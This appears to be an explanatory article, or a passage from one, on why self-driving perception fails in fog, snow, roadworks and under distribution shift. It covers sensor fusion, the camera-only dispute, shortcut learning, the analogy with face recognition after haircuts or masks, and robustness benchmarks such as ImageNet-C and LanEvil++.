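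The program found lines up to 40 metres ahead, the edge of the area it examined, but only up to 25 metres in bad weather. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers these distances in 1.3 and 0.8 seconds. Both distances come from inspecting example scenes rather than from a separate measurement of range.

The program had difficulty with worn and missing markings, among other cases. The labels may contribute to this, because annotators marked only the lines they could see in the scans and, unlike CULane's annotators, did not continue them across worn stretches. Beránek and colleagues didn't run a camera detector on the same drives, so their scores don't show that lidar finds lanes better than a camera. They give three references for lidar's robustness to low light and glare, but one is labelled a placeholder.

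### Why radar penetrates fog but misses paint

Car radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres. Fog droplets and airborne dust particles are mostly a few hundredths of a millimetre across or smaller. Particles so much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little of the signal, so radar can detect a car through fog that blocks both camera and lidar. But raindrops can be several millimetres across, and heavy rain weakens the signal and adds false echoes.

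The long wavelength is also why radar generally can't detect lane lines. A thin layer of paint on asphalt changes the echo very little, and at a shallow angle a flat road reflects most of the signal away from the car. Resolution is another limit, because a radar that can separate directions one degree apart can only distinguish points at least 87 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres, nearly six times the width of a 15-centimetre line. Radar can still help with lane keeping indirectly, by tracking the cars ahead or a metal guardrail, but neither always follows the lane.

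### Lanes from a stored map

A detailed map can store the position of every lane line to within a few centimetres, but to use it, a car must first work out exactly where it is. The trade publication Automotive Dive describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, matches such maps with live sensor data. A system of this kind does not need visible paint to locate the lanes. The software lines up kerbs, poles and building fronts with their stored positions to calculate the car's position and direction, then converts the stored lane lines into positions relative to the car.

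A lane line stored in the map can be misplaced if the car's estimated position or direction is wrong. A direction error shifts distant lines most. Together, a position error of 10 centimetres and a direction error of 0.2 degrees can misplace a line 50 metres ahead by up to 27 centimetres, which is acceptable in a lane that leaves 85 centimetres on each side. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, so the car also needs its sensors to match landmarks to the map. Fog shortens the range at which the sensors detect landmarks, snowbanks hide kerbs, and an open plain may have few landmarks to match.

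Roadworks cause a different kind of failure. If a crew moves a lane two metres to the left, the buildings and poles stay where they were, so the car calculates its own position correctly but places the lane in its old position with high confidence. Only cones, signs and temporary lines show the change. A rule that favours the map when paint is faint works well on a worn road, but at roadworks it can favour the old lane over faint temporary lines. Every car that uses the map has the same error until someone updates it.

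Roadworks remain difficult for Waymo's cars even with maps and several types of sensor. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into such zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

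Waymo had already tried to fix the problem in June, when it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These accounts don't name an outdated map as the cause. The cars may have detected the cones but misinterpreted them, an error that another sensor would not correct.

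### Finding a snow-covered lane from roadside posts

Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025), in *SnowyLane*, replace the map with knowledge of how engineers build German rural roads. White posts called delineators stand half a metre outside the edge lines, and each lane is 3.5 metres wide. The distance between a left and a right post therefore reveals the number of lanes:

number of lanes = (distance between posts − 1.0) / lane width

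The program detects the posts with a camera or lidar, joins successive posts with a Bézier curve, and shifts the curve half a metre inwards to get the edge line. The midpoints between left and right posts give the centre line, and a distance of 8 metres between left and right posts means two lanes. The program can extend a curve about 10 metres past the last post before the errors become large.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, using 20,000 frames in summer and 20,000 at each of three levels of snow, the highest of which hides the road and its markings completely. They compared the method with three existing lane detectors, including those by Pan and colleagues and Qin and colleagues. The table shows accuracy in heavy snow, measured as the share of points placed correctly on the road, where 1 is perfect.

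| Method | Sensor | Trained in summer | Trained in snow | Trained in snow, with snowfall added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' lane detector | Camera | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Qin and colleagues' lane detector | Camera | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Posts, found by Faster R-CNN | Camera | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Posts, found by PV-RCNN | Lidar | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector for camera images, found no white posts against snow when it had been trained on posts against green fields. After training on winter images, it matched PV-RCNN, a standard lidar detector. The posts had been in the images all along, so much of the original failure came from distribution shift. PV-RCNN needed no winter training, presumably because a post has the same shape in both seasons. Simulated snowfall hardly affected PV-RCNN but ruined Faster R-CNN's performance.

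Qin and colleagues' detector, trained on summer images, still placed 62 per cent of points correctly in images of heavy snow, where the lines were invisible. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that every road in the simulator had two lanes of the same width, so the detector had learned the standard layout. On a road with a different layout, it could mark a convincing lane in the wrong place.

Some of the results are hard to explain. The lidar version scored only 0.15 in summer, when conditions should have been easier. In light snow, Pan and colleagues' detector placed 92 per cent of points correctly in the image after winter training, but only 6 per cent correctly on the road. The error may come from converting image positions to road positions, so the advantage of the posts over ordinary lane detectors is less certain than it appears in the table.

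After winter training, most of the lane detectors did slightly better than the post method on a separate safety score. The posts are about 30 metres apart and the program often detected only the next one, which gave it a shorter view of the road ahead. The simulated cars drove at 50 kilometres an hour, and a short view matters more at higher speeds. The method also needs posts that ploughs haven't buried or knocked over.

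### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. In early fusion, the software merges the measurements before it detects anything, for instance by adding lidar distances to the matching camera pixels. It can then detect a line that would be too faint to detect in the image or the lidar returns alone.

Early fusion depends on precise alignment in space and time. If the lidar scan is 25 milliseconds older than the image, a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour moves 75 centimetres between the two. The software has to correct for that movement or it will attach distances to the wrong pixels. A network can also learn to rely too heavily on one sensor. If the camera supplied the best evidence in nearly all the training data, the network may give the lidar little weight and may not have learned to cope when the camera is blinded.

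In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their results. A common method weights each position by the inverse square of its stated uncertainty σ:

combined position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the camera detector places a line 1.7 metres to the right of the car, while the lidar detector mistakes a tar seam for the line and places it at 1.1 metres. If both report an uncertainty of 10 centimetres, averaging them puts the line at 1.4 metres, where neither sensor found anything. A large disagreement usually means one detection is wrong, so the software has to choose one or slow down rather than average them.

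Choosing between the sensors requires accurate uncertainty estimates. If glare disturbs the camera but its detector still reports an uncertainty of 5 centimetres against the lidar's 10, the camera gets 80 per cent of the weight. Late fusion also discards evidence that is too weak for either detector to report. But it lets an engineer see which sensor reported what, and the system can keep working if one sensor fails completely.

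### When sensors fail together

If the same conditions affect two sensors, using both adds less safety than their separate miss rates suggest. Suppose the air is clear 95 per cent of the time and foggy 5 per cent, and a camera and a lidar miss vehicles ahead at the rates below. Assume also that their misses are independent within each kind of weather.

| Weather | Share of time | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
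|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 5% | 3% | 0.15% |
| Fog | 5% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Overall | 100% | 8.75% | 5.35% | 2.1% |

The overall figure for joint misses is

0.95 × 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.021

If the sensors failed independently, both would miss at a rate of 0.0875 × 0.0535, or about 0.5 per cent. The true rate is more than four times as high, and 93 per cent of the joint misses happen in fog.

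Better detection in clear air therefore makes little difference here. Halving the camera's miss rate in clear air leaves the share of vehicles that both sensors miss at 2.1 per cent, whereas halving the lidar's miss rate in fog lowers it to 1.1 per cent. Adding a radar that missed 10 per cent of vehicles in any weather, independently of the other sensors, would lower the share missed by all three to 0.2 per cent. Radar generally can't detect lane lines, so this benefit doesn't extend to them.

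These figures assume that the car reacts when either sensor detects something, so it also reacts to each sensor's false alarms. If it reacted only when both detected something, it would have fewer false alarms but would miss 90 per cent of vehicles in fog. The choice between these rules is central to the dispute over whether extra sensors help.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone. In a post quoted by Jalopnik, Elon Musk wrote, "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution.

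The noise problem is real. A radar with poor vertical resolution can confuse a bridge over the road with a stopped car, and a system that relies on it will brake unnecessarily. But ideal fusion would give a misleading reading little or no weight, so adding a sensor would never make the estimate worse. Musk's argument therefore applies to a particular radar and the software that combined it with the cameras, and doesn't show that radar has no useful information to add.

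He may have accepted this himself. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, describes a private message in which he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. NHTSA has asked Tesla for records about an internal document called "Radar Saves Us".

Human drivers show that vision can be enough for ordinary driving. They are weaker evidence for relying on cameras alone in fog, where people also crash because they can't see. A camera-only car could slow down as a careful driver would, if it recognised the problem in time.

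Waymo argues for using several types of sensor because they have different weaknesses. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, which Waymo (2024) said cover the surroundings up to 500 metres away. As it prepared to begin fully driverless operation with this system, Waymo (2026) described 17-megapixel cameras with built-in cleaning, and lidar and radar as a backup when a camera's view is limited. It also said that lidar had become much cheaper, which makes cost a weaker reason to leave it out. The company gave no test results for these claims, and it has as much commercial interest in its approach as Tesla has in cameras.

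Jalopnik also favours radar, but its statement that low visibility has little effect on lidar is wrong for dense fog. Cameras and lidar can fail at the same time in those conditions, so radar is a more useful addition to a camera than lidar is.

The strongest evidence against Tesla's position comes from NHTSA's investigation of about 3.2 million cars. The agency was examining six crashes for a possible link to poor visibility, in addition to the nine described earlier, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). In many of the crashes it reviewed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare and dust hardly affect radar, so a good radar might have detected some of these vehicles. But the investigation hasn't shown that radar would have prevented the crashes, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing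 how far the cars drove in such conditions.

Tesla's driverless record is still short. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI and then edited. By a standard statistical rule, zero injuries in that distance are compatible with a true rate of almost one per million miles. The cars also keep to low-speed streets and car parks. Waymo had driven 170 million miles by May 2026 and, by its own account, had 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers on its routes, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported. The two companies differ in maps, software and operating areas as well as sensors, so comparing their totals can't isolate the effect of the sensors.

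The totals may also leave out the hardest weather. Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow while preparing for winter service. It opened in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing in snow that November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). That same month, it halted service in the San Francisco Bay Area before heavy rain and flooding, a week after several of its taxis had stalled in wet weather. Such pauses are sensible, but they mean that a low crash rate is weak evidence of how the cars would handle a severe storm.

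Adding more types of sensor hasn't solved the problem of standing water. Cameras, lidar and radar mostly detect the surface of muddy water, so none of them reliably measures its depth. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into a creek. Waymo then recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, including cars with its newest system. In August a Tesla Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel, hit a large water-filled pothole in a car park at 5 miles an hour with a safety monitor on board. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) lists Waymo's remedies, which include tighter rules for heavy rain and keeping cars out of areas where flash floods could occur.

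## Changed appearance and the comparison with phone face recognition

Distribution shift can make a learned model fail even on a sharp, complete image. Research on hair, beards, masks and ageing only partly supports the popular comparison of a self-driving car to a phone that no longer recognises its owner after a haircut.

### Covariate shift

Training searches for the model with the lowest average error on a set of examples:

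average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its label, h(xᵢ) is the model's output, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the difference between output and label. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, explain that this method assumes the images in use come from the same distribution as the training images. This means each kind of scene should be about as common in both. Sara Beery said in a 2024 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that this assumption never holds in the real world. One of her examples is a model that fails on images with snow because it was trained on images from another season. Another is a camera update on Google's Street View cars, which changes the images even though the streets stay the same.

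Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not:

P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_use(y | x)

P(x) is the probability of encountering image x, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct label for it. California long marked many of its lanes with rows of raised ceramic dots. The correct label for an image of these dots is "lane line" wherever the detector was trained, but a detector trained on painted roads in Beijing may have had no examples of them.

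An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that a detector makes errors in 1 per cent of ordinary frames and in 40 per cent of frames with temporary yellow lines. If one training frame in 1,000 shows temporary lines, the average error is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% = 1.04%

On a route where one frame in five shows them, it is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%

The detector is the same in both cases. Training also does little to correct the weakness, because cutting the error on temporary lines from 40 to 1 per cent would lower the average training error by only 0.04 percentage points.

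Yellow lines can also cause concept shift, which differs from covariate shift in that the relationship between the input and the correct answer changes. In Germany, temporary yellow lines override the white ones beside them. In the United States, a yellow line normally separates opposing traffic or marks the left edge of a divided road. The system may therefore need to interpret the same yellow line differently in each country. More training images from one country won't fix this, because the system also has to know which country it is in.

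Changes that seem trivial to a person can impair a vision system. *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, a letter by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, describes a factory inspection system that was trained on images from a single month and performed worse when the factory's lighting changed. Ng writes that most of the practical robustness problems he sees come from such ordinary changes rather than deliberate attacks.

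Image recognition systems can also fail to identify a familiar object in an unusual position, such as an overturned truck. Anthony (2019), in *Expert Answers*, interviewed Anh Nguyen, a computer scientist at Auburn University who had tested such systems on familiar objects in unfamiliar poses. The systems labelled only about 3 per cent of them correctly. Gizmodo Australia reported that the researchers had altered the objects' positions "slightly", but Nguyen spoke of random positions and rotations, most of which a car will never encounter. The result shows that a network can fail to recognise a familiar object even when no detail is lost, but it doesn't show how often cars make this error.

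Roadworks are common on highways, as Sullivan (2026) points out in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash*, but each site has its own arrangement of cones, signs and old paint. So a training set can include thousands of sites and still contain nothing like the next one. The article quotes a Road & Track account of 13 events behind Waymo's June recall. In Phoenix in April, cars drove six times past ramp closure signs into construction zones. In San Francisco in May, they drove seven times between cones that closed a lane. The account doesn't establish whether unfamiliar appearance caused any of these events.

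### Shortcut learning

Whether covariate shift causes errors depends on which features of the image the model uses. In shortcut learning, a model relies on features that merely accompanied the right answer in training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem. They point to related findings in animal psychology and education, which suggest that it may affect learning systems in general. A pupil who memorises old answers to pass an exam, for example, is taking a similar shortcut.

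Training favours shortcuts because they work on the training data. Suppose bright paint correctly identifies the lane line in 95 per cent of training images and fails in the rest because the paint is worn. Suppose also that the line's usual position in the image identifies it in 99 per cent, because the recording cars nearly always drove in the middle of a standard lane. A model that can use only one of these cues will have a lower training error if it uses position. If roadworks then move the lines a metre to the left, position may identify the line in only 10 per cent of images, while paint still identifies it in 95 per cent.

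The lane detector from the previous section, which placed lines under simulated snow, relied on a similar shortcut. The shortcut made the detector seem skilled because the simulator's roads were uniform.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that networks tend to learn the easiest features, such as background or texture, instead of those that define an object. According to the paper, this problem persists when the collected images share a bias, such as similar backgrounds. Collecting many more images may therefore not remove the shortcut if they all come from the same few cities.

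### How face verification works

Face verification checks whether two images show the same person. The software finds the face, aligns it to a standard frontal view, and uses a neural network to convert it into a list of numbers called an embedding. One widely used network, ArcFace, converts a face image of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers, according to *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022). It is trained to produce similar embeddings for images of the same person and different ones for images of different people.

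When an owner sets up the system, it stores one or more embeddings as a template. At each later attempt, it computes a new embedding and compares it with the template. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two embeddings. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The system accepts the face if the score exceeds a threshold. The system's owner sets this threshold to implement a policy, according to slides by Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates face recognition algorithms. If the threshold is too high, the system rejects the right person (a false non-match), and if it is too low, the system accepts a stranger (a false match).

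The following scores are invented. Suppose that the owner's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and that the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is then

(0.50 − 0.70) / 0.08 = −2.5

standard deviations from the mean, and about 0.6 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point. If a haircut lowers the mean to 0.62, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations below it, and the system rejects the owner in about 6.7 per cent of attempts. A drop of 11 per cent in the average score has made rejection almost 11 times as likely.

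A lower threshold would undo this, but at a price. Suppose that strangers' scores average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Situation | Owner's mean score | Threshold | Owner rejected | Stranger accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the haircut | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.6% | 1 in 32,000 |
| After the haircut | 0.62 | 0.50 | 6.7% | 1 in 32,000 |
| After, with a lower threshold | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.6% | 1 in 1,500 |

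The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but the haircut is the same every time, so an owner who fails once is more likely to fail again.

### Beards and hair

Beards are the best-measured counterpart to this example. In *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023) used software to measure how much of each photograph showed facial hair, then compared pairs of photographs with two face recognition networks. The mean score for two photographs of the same Caucasian man was 0.74 when both showed a very large beard, and 0.67 when he was clean-shaven in one and had a large beard in the other.

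That drop of 0.07 is close to the 0.08 in the example, but the errors were far rarer. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, each occurred in roughly one comparison in 20,000. The photographs were frontal mugshots taken in controlled lighting, and most pairs of the same man scored well above the threshold, so a lower average score doesn't have to cause many rejections.

Comparisons between strangers provide better evidence that the networks use beards to identify people. Ozturk and colleagues set a single threshold that gave Caucasian men one false match per 10,000 comparisons overall. At that threshold, pairs of strangers who both had very large beards produced about 10 false matches per 10,000 comparisons, while pairs of one bearded and one clean-shaven man produced only about 0.4. Using separate thresholds for different amounts of facial hair reduced this difference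 from 26-fold to 1.3-fold.

In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024), one test paired clean-shaven and fully bearded photographs of the same man, taken no more than five years apart. In the pairs showing different men, both had full beards. Fifteen models gave the right answer for 92.6 per cent of pairs on average, compared with more than 99 per cent for random pairs from the same collection. The average counts both false matches and false non-matches, and Wu and colleagues designed the test to be difficult, so it doesn't predict how often a bearded man will fail to unlock a phone. Training data also affected the result. The same five methods scored 93.5 to 95.7 per cent with one training set and 90.4 to 92.8 per cent with the other two.

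More training data alone may not remove the effect of facial hair on face recognition. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) compares models trained on three datasets of different sizes. Even with the largest dataset, scores fell when one face was clean-shaven and the other was not.

Bhatta and colleagues sorted photographs of Caucasian women by how much of the cropped image their head hair filled. Two photographs of the same woman scored lower on average when hair filled less than 25 per cent of one and more than 50 per cent of the other than when it filled a similar share of both. This comes closest to testing the effect of a haircut, but the result is a graph of scores, with no failure rate.

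They mainly asked why face recognition rejects women more often than men. They excluded bald and bearded people, then matched each woman's photograph with a man's in which the hair covered nearly the same area. Before matching, women's same-person scores were lower than men's by 0.21 standard deviations among Caucasians and by 0.28 among African Americans. After matching, both gaps were below 0.01.

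The gap's near disappearance is less certain than it looks from those figures, because matching left few pairs of images of the same person. Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of the same size to see how much the gap varied by chance. Across six comparisons, the matched gap was between 0.8 and 2.3 standard deviations below the random average. They say the result is highly unlikely to be due to chance, but that claim is too strong for the comparisons at the lower end of that range.

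Other work gives mixed support. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that women's same-person scores are at least as good as men's when the face fills an equal share of the image. But in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Albiero and colleagues removed photographs in which hair or a hat partly covered the forehead, and the accuracy gap between women and men remained. Both results can be right, because hair can cover the sides of a face and leave the forehead clear. Bhatta and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Lu and others, which found that modern networks handle most variation in facial hair.

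The papers by Ozturk, Wu, Bhatta and Albiero all found that hair affects scores, but they share a co-author, Kevin Bowyer of the University of Notre Dame, and all used the same mugshot collection, MORPH. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies. None of the four tested a phone.

### Masks and age

Face masks cause a much larger and better-documented loss of accuracy. In 2020, NIST tested algorithms developed before the pandemic by comparing ordinary portraits with webcam images to which it had digitally added masks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that in this test of 89 algorithms and 6.2 million photographs, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3 per cent of people without masks and 5 per cent with them. Some algorithms that were competitive on uncovered faces failed on 20 to 50 per cent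 of masked images.

A mask hides the mouth and usually the nose, so some of the errors come from lost information. But light blue masks caused fewer errors than black ones. Two masks of the same shape hide the same skin, so any difference between them must come from how the algorithm processes the mask itself.

Algorithms submitted later made about a quarter fewer errors on average, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*, which credits developers who trained their algorithms for masks. However, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, had no information on whether any particular algorithm was designed for masks, though their results suggested that a number of developers had adapted theirs. If training caused the improvement, some of the original loss of accuracy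 came from distribution shift. The remaining errors could come from hidden facial features or incomplete training.

Age changes a face more slowly. NIST (2021) reports that algorithms miss more matches as the time between two photographs increases. Grother's slides illustrate how much the technology has improved with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. For one of them, a threshold low enough to accept the pair would also have accepted 48 per cent of pairs of strangers. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched the photographs strongly, with fewer than one pair of strangers in two million scoring as high. A single pair of photographs gives no general error rate, and because Lennon is famous, his pictures may well have been in the training data.

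### The haircut story

Apple's Face ID, the best-known phone system, uses a depth map and an infrared image of the face instead of an ordinary photograph. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) describes a projector that casts more than 30,000 infrared dots on the face, from which the phone makes the depth map. A neural network turns the map and the image into a mathematical representation, and the phone compares this with stored representations of the owner's face in several poses. The infrared light makes the system largely independent of room lighting, and a new hairstyle does not change the shape of the nose, cheeks or eye sockets.

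The phone also updates its template. After a successful match, it may keep the new representation for a limited number of later attempts. If a match fails but the score exceeds a second, lower threshold, and the owner immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds the result to the template. In the invented example, about 95 per cent of the owner's rejected attempts after the haircut would score above a second threshold of 0.40, so entering the passcode once would usually start the adjustment.

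Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* says Face ID adapts to make-up and to a growing beard. After a more significant change, such as shaving off a full beard, it says the phone asks for the passcode before updating the face data. Neither this page nor the 2017 guide mentions haircuts, and Apple's *Facial matching security* refers only to dramatic changes in facial hair or make-up. Apple says Face ID works with hats and scarves, which cover hair and can hide more of the face than most haircuts change.

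The story may have originated in MacRumors' *Apple Shares In-Depth Security Info on Face ID in New White Paper* (2017), which gives "a significant haircut" as a second example alongside the beard. The reporter may have added the haircut. Either way, it was an example of when the phone would ask for a passcode, not a report of a test or of owners being locked out.

The haircut story is therefore an illustration and not a documented finding about phones. It is plausible for systems that use ordinary photographs, especially if the haircut covers or uncovers much of the face. There is no public evidence that a haircut affects Face ID, and Apple publishes no rejection rate for owners whose appearance has changed.

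Face recognition failures among people with facial differences are a better example of unfamiliar appearance. Schneier's *Failures in Face Recognition* quotes a WIRED article in which such people say that face unlocking on phones often doesn't work for them. Some also said they couldn't use public services because face verification had failed. Schneier blames engineers who considered too narrow a range of faces. These personal accounts don't include failure rates, but they are first-hand reports of real failures.

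### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison with phone face recognition holds for the basic mechanism, since both systems can rely on features that often helped in training. A face recognition network can rely on a beard to tell people apart, and a lane detector can rely on the standard position of a line. Either system can then fail on a clear image that a person would find easy, because the person uses different features.

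People do not always ignore hair, however. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes a study in which 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame sorted photographs of suspects they did not know. Some rejected genuine photographs of a suspect because the hairstyle was different. The researchers noticed this during the experiment but had not set out to measure it. People recognise a friend after a haircut partly because they have seen that friend many times, from many angles and with different hair. A phone's template and a driving model's training data need similar variety.

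A phone that fails to recognise its owner can ask for a passcode, so its makers can set a high threshold for a match and accept some rejections of the owner. Apple's phones require the passcode after five failed attempts. A moving car can't wait in the same way, because it has to keep steering. If entering a passcode takes three seconds, a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 90 metres in that time. In driver assistance, the nearest equivalent to the passcode is an attentive driver. A driverless car has no driver to take over, and stopping on a motorway can be dangerous.

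A phone also has an easier learning problem. It has to recognise one owner, who can confirm their identity with the passcode when a match fails. A lane detector has no stored template of the line ahead, unless the car carries a detailed map, and nothing confirms the right answer after an error. A driver's steering correction offers a clue, but the driver may have been avoiding a pothole. The same model also usually serves a whole fleet, so its makers have to check that a change made to help in one city does no harm in another.

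The comparison with phone face recognition is weakest for badly faded paint. A haircut leaves the face in place and may uncover more of it, so a better-trained network could still recognise the owner. When paint fades badly, the image loses some of the information about the marking, and training can't restore it. A face mask is a closer parallel, because it hides part of the face and makes the rest of the image unfamiliar.

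## Robustness tests and training that improves robustness

Researchers measure how much unfamiliar or damaged images worsen a model's performance by altering test images. A corruption benchmark is a test set with noise, blur, weather or similar effects added at several levels of severity. Researchers can also add these effects to the training images, which is the simplest of several ways to make a model more robust.

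### How a corruption benchmark works

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that later robustness tests have followed. It uses programs to apply 15 effects to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by the object in the picture. The effects fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital changes such as heavy compression. Each effect has five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 altered versions. The effects change the image but not the object in it, so the correct label stays the same and the benchmark is a controlled test of covariate shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these effects, because the test should measure how a network handles effects that were absent from its training.

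For each effect c, the corruption error (CE) adds up a network's error rates E at the five severities s. It then divides the total by the same total for AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012:

CE_c = Σ E_s,c (network) / Σ E_s,c (AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 effects:

mCE = (1/15) × Σ CE_c

Dividing by AlexNet's error rates stops hard effects such as fog from outweighing mild ones such as a change in brightness. AlexNet therefore has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 100 per cent by definition. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 per cent, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on altered photographs, but only 55 per cent as many on unaltered ones (an error rate of 23.9 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for AlexNet).

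A low mCE can therefore come from general skill and not from any resistance to the effects. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each network's error rate on unaltered images:

relative CE_c = Σ (E_s,c − E_clean) (network) / Σ (E_s,c − E_clean) (AlexNet)

Suppose fog raises AlexNet's average error from 44 to 80 per cent and a newer network's from 24 to 60 per cent. The newer network's corruption error (CE) is 60/80, or 75 per cent, but its relative CE is 36/36, or 100 per cent, because both networks' error rises by 36 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress in relative robustness between AlexNet and ResNet.

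### Shadows, cracks and reflections

ImageNet-C usually alters the whole image, whereas shadows and tar seams affect only part of it and do harm by resembling or hiding lane lines. Zhang and colleagues call such effects environmental illusions. Their July 2026 benchmark, LanEvil++, covers 14 categories of them and includes the tests described earlier, in which road damage pushed OpenPilot off course. They chose the categories partly from US and British crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views as contributing factors.

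The benchmark contains 94 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each altered scene has an unaltered version with the same road and route, so the difference between the two scores isolates the effect of the alteration. Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 simulated images without the effects and tested them on another 50,292. The table shows the average loss across the seven detectors, in percentage points, calculated from their individual results.

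| Category | Effects | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, railings, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, but reflections reduced the F1 score slightly more than shadows did. Over the whole benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.3 points and the F1 score by 10.5.

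The F1 score falls further than accuracy because it scores whole lines, while accuracy scores individual points. Accuracy is the share of points on the true lines that the detector places within 20 pixels of their true position. For the F1 score, a detected line counts as correct only if more than 85 per cent of its points are correct. If a shadow lowers a line's share of correct points from 90 to 84 per cent, accuracy on that line drops by 6 percentage points, but the whole line counts as a miss in the F1 score.

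Both measures tolerate larger position errors the farther a line is from the car. At the full resolution of the 1,280-pixel camera described earlier, 20 pixels correspond to 31 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and 94 centimetres at 30 metres. At 30 metres, a detector can therefore misplace a point on the line by more than the 85 centimetres the car had to spare in the earlier steering examples, and the point still counts as correct.

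GANet, a detector that finds separate points and groups them into lines, lost the most accuracy, falling from 88.1 to 80.6 per cent. Pan and colleagues' segmentation detector lost the least, but it was the least accurate, and its 69.4 per cent without the effects was far below GANet's score with them. The size of the loss alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector. LaneFormer, which relates distant parts of the image to one another, had the highest accuracy both without the effects (90.0 per cent) and with them (84.7 per cent).

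Severity mattered more than the choice of detector. The mildest versions of the effects lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and the F1 score by 6.9 points on average, while the strongest lowered them by 19.1 and 33.9 points. In a small trial with 100 images per combination, two effects together did far less than twice the harm of one. GANet lost 8.9 points on average with combined effects, compared with 7.5 for single effects.

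None of the 14 effects fades the paint, so road trials remain the most direct evidence on worn markings. LanEvil++ covers false lines that could be mistaken for real markings.

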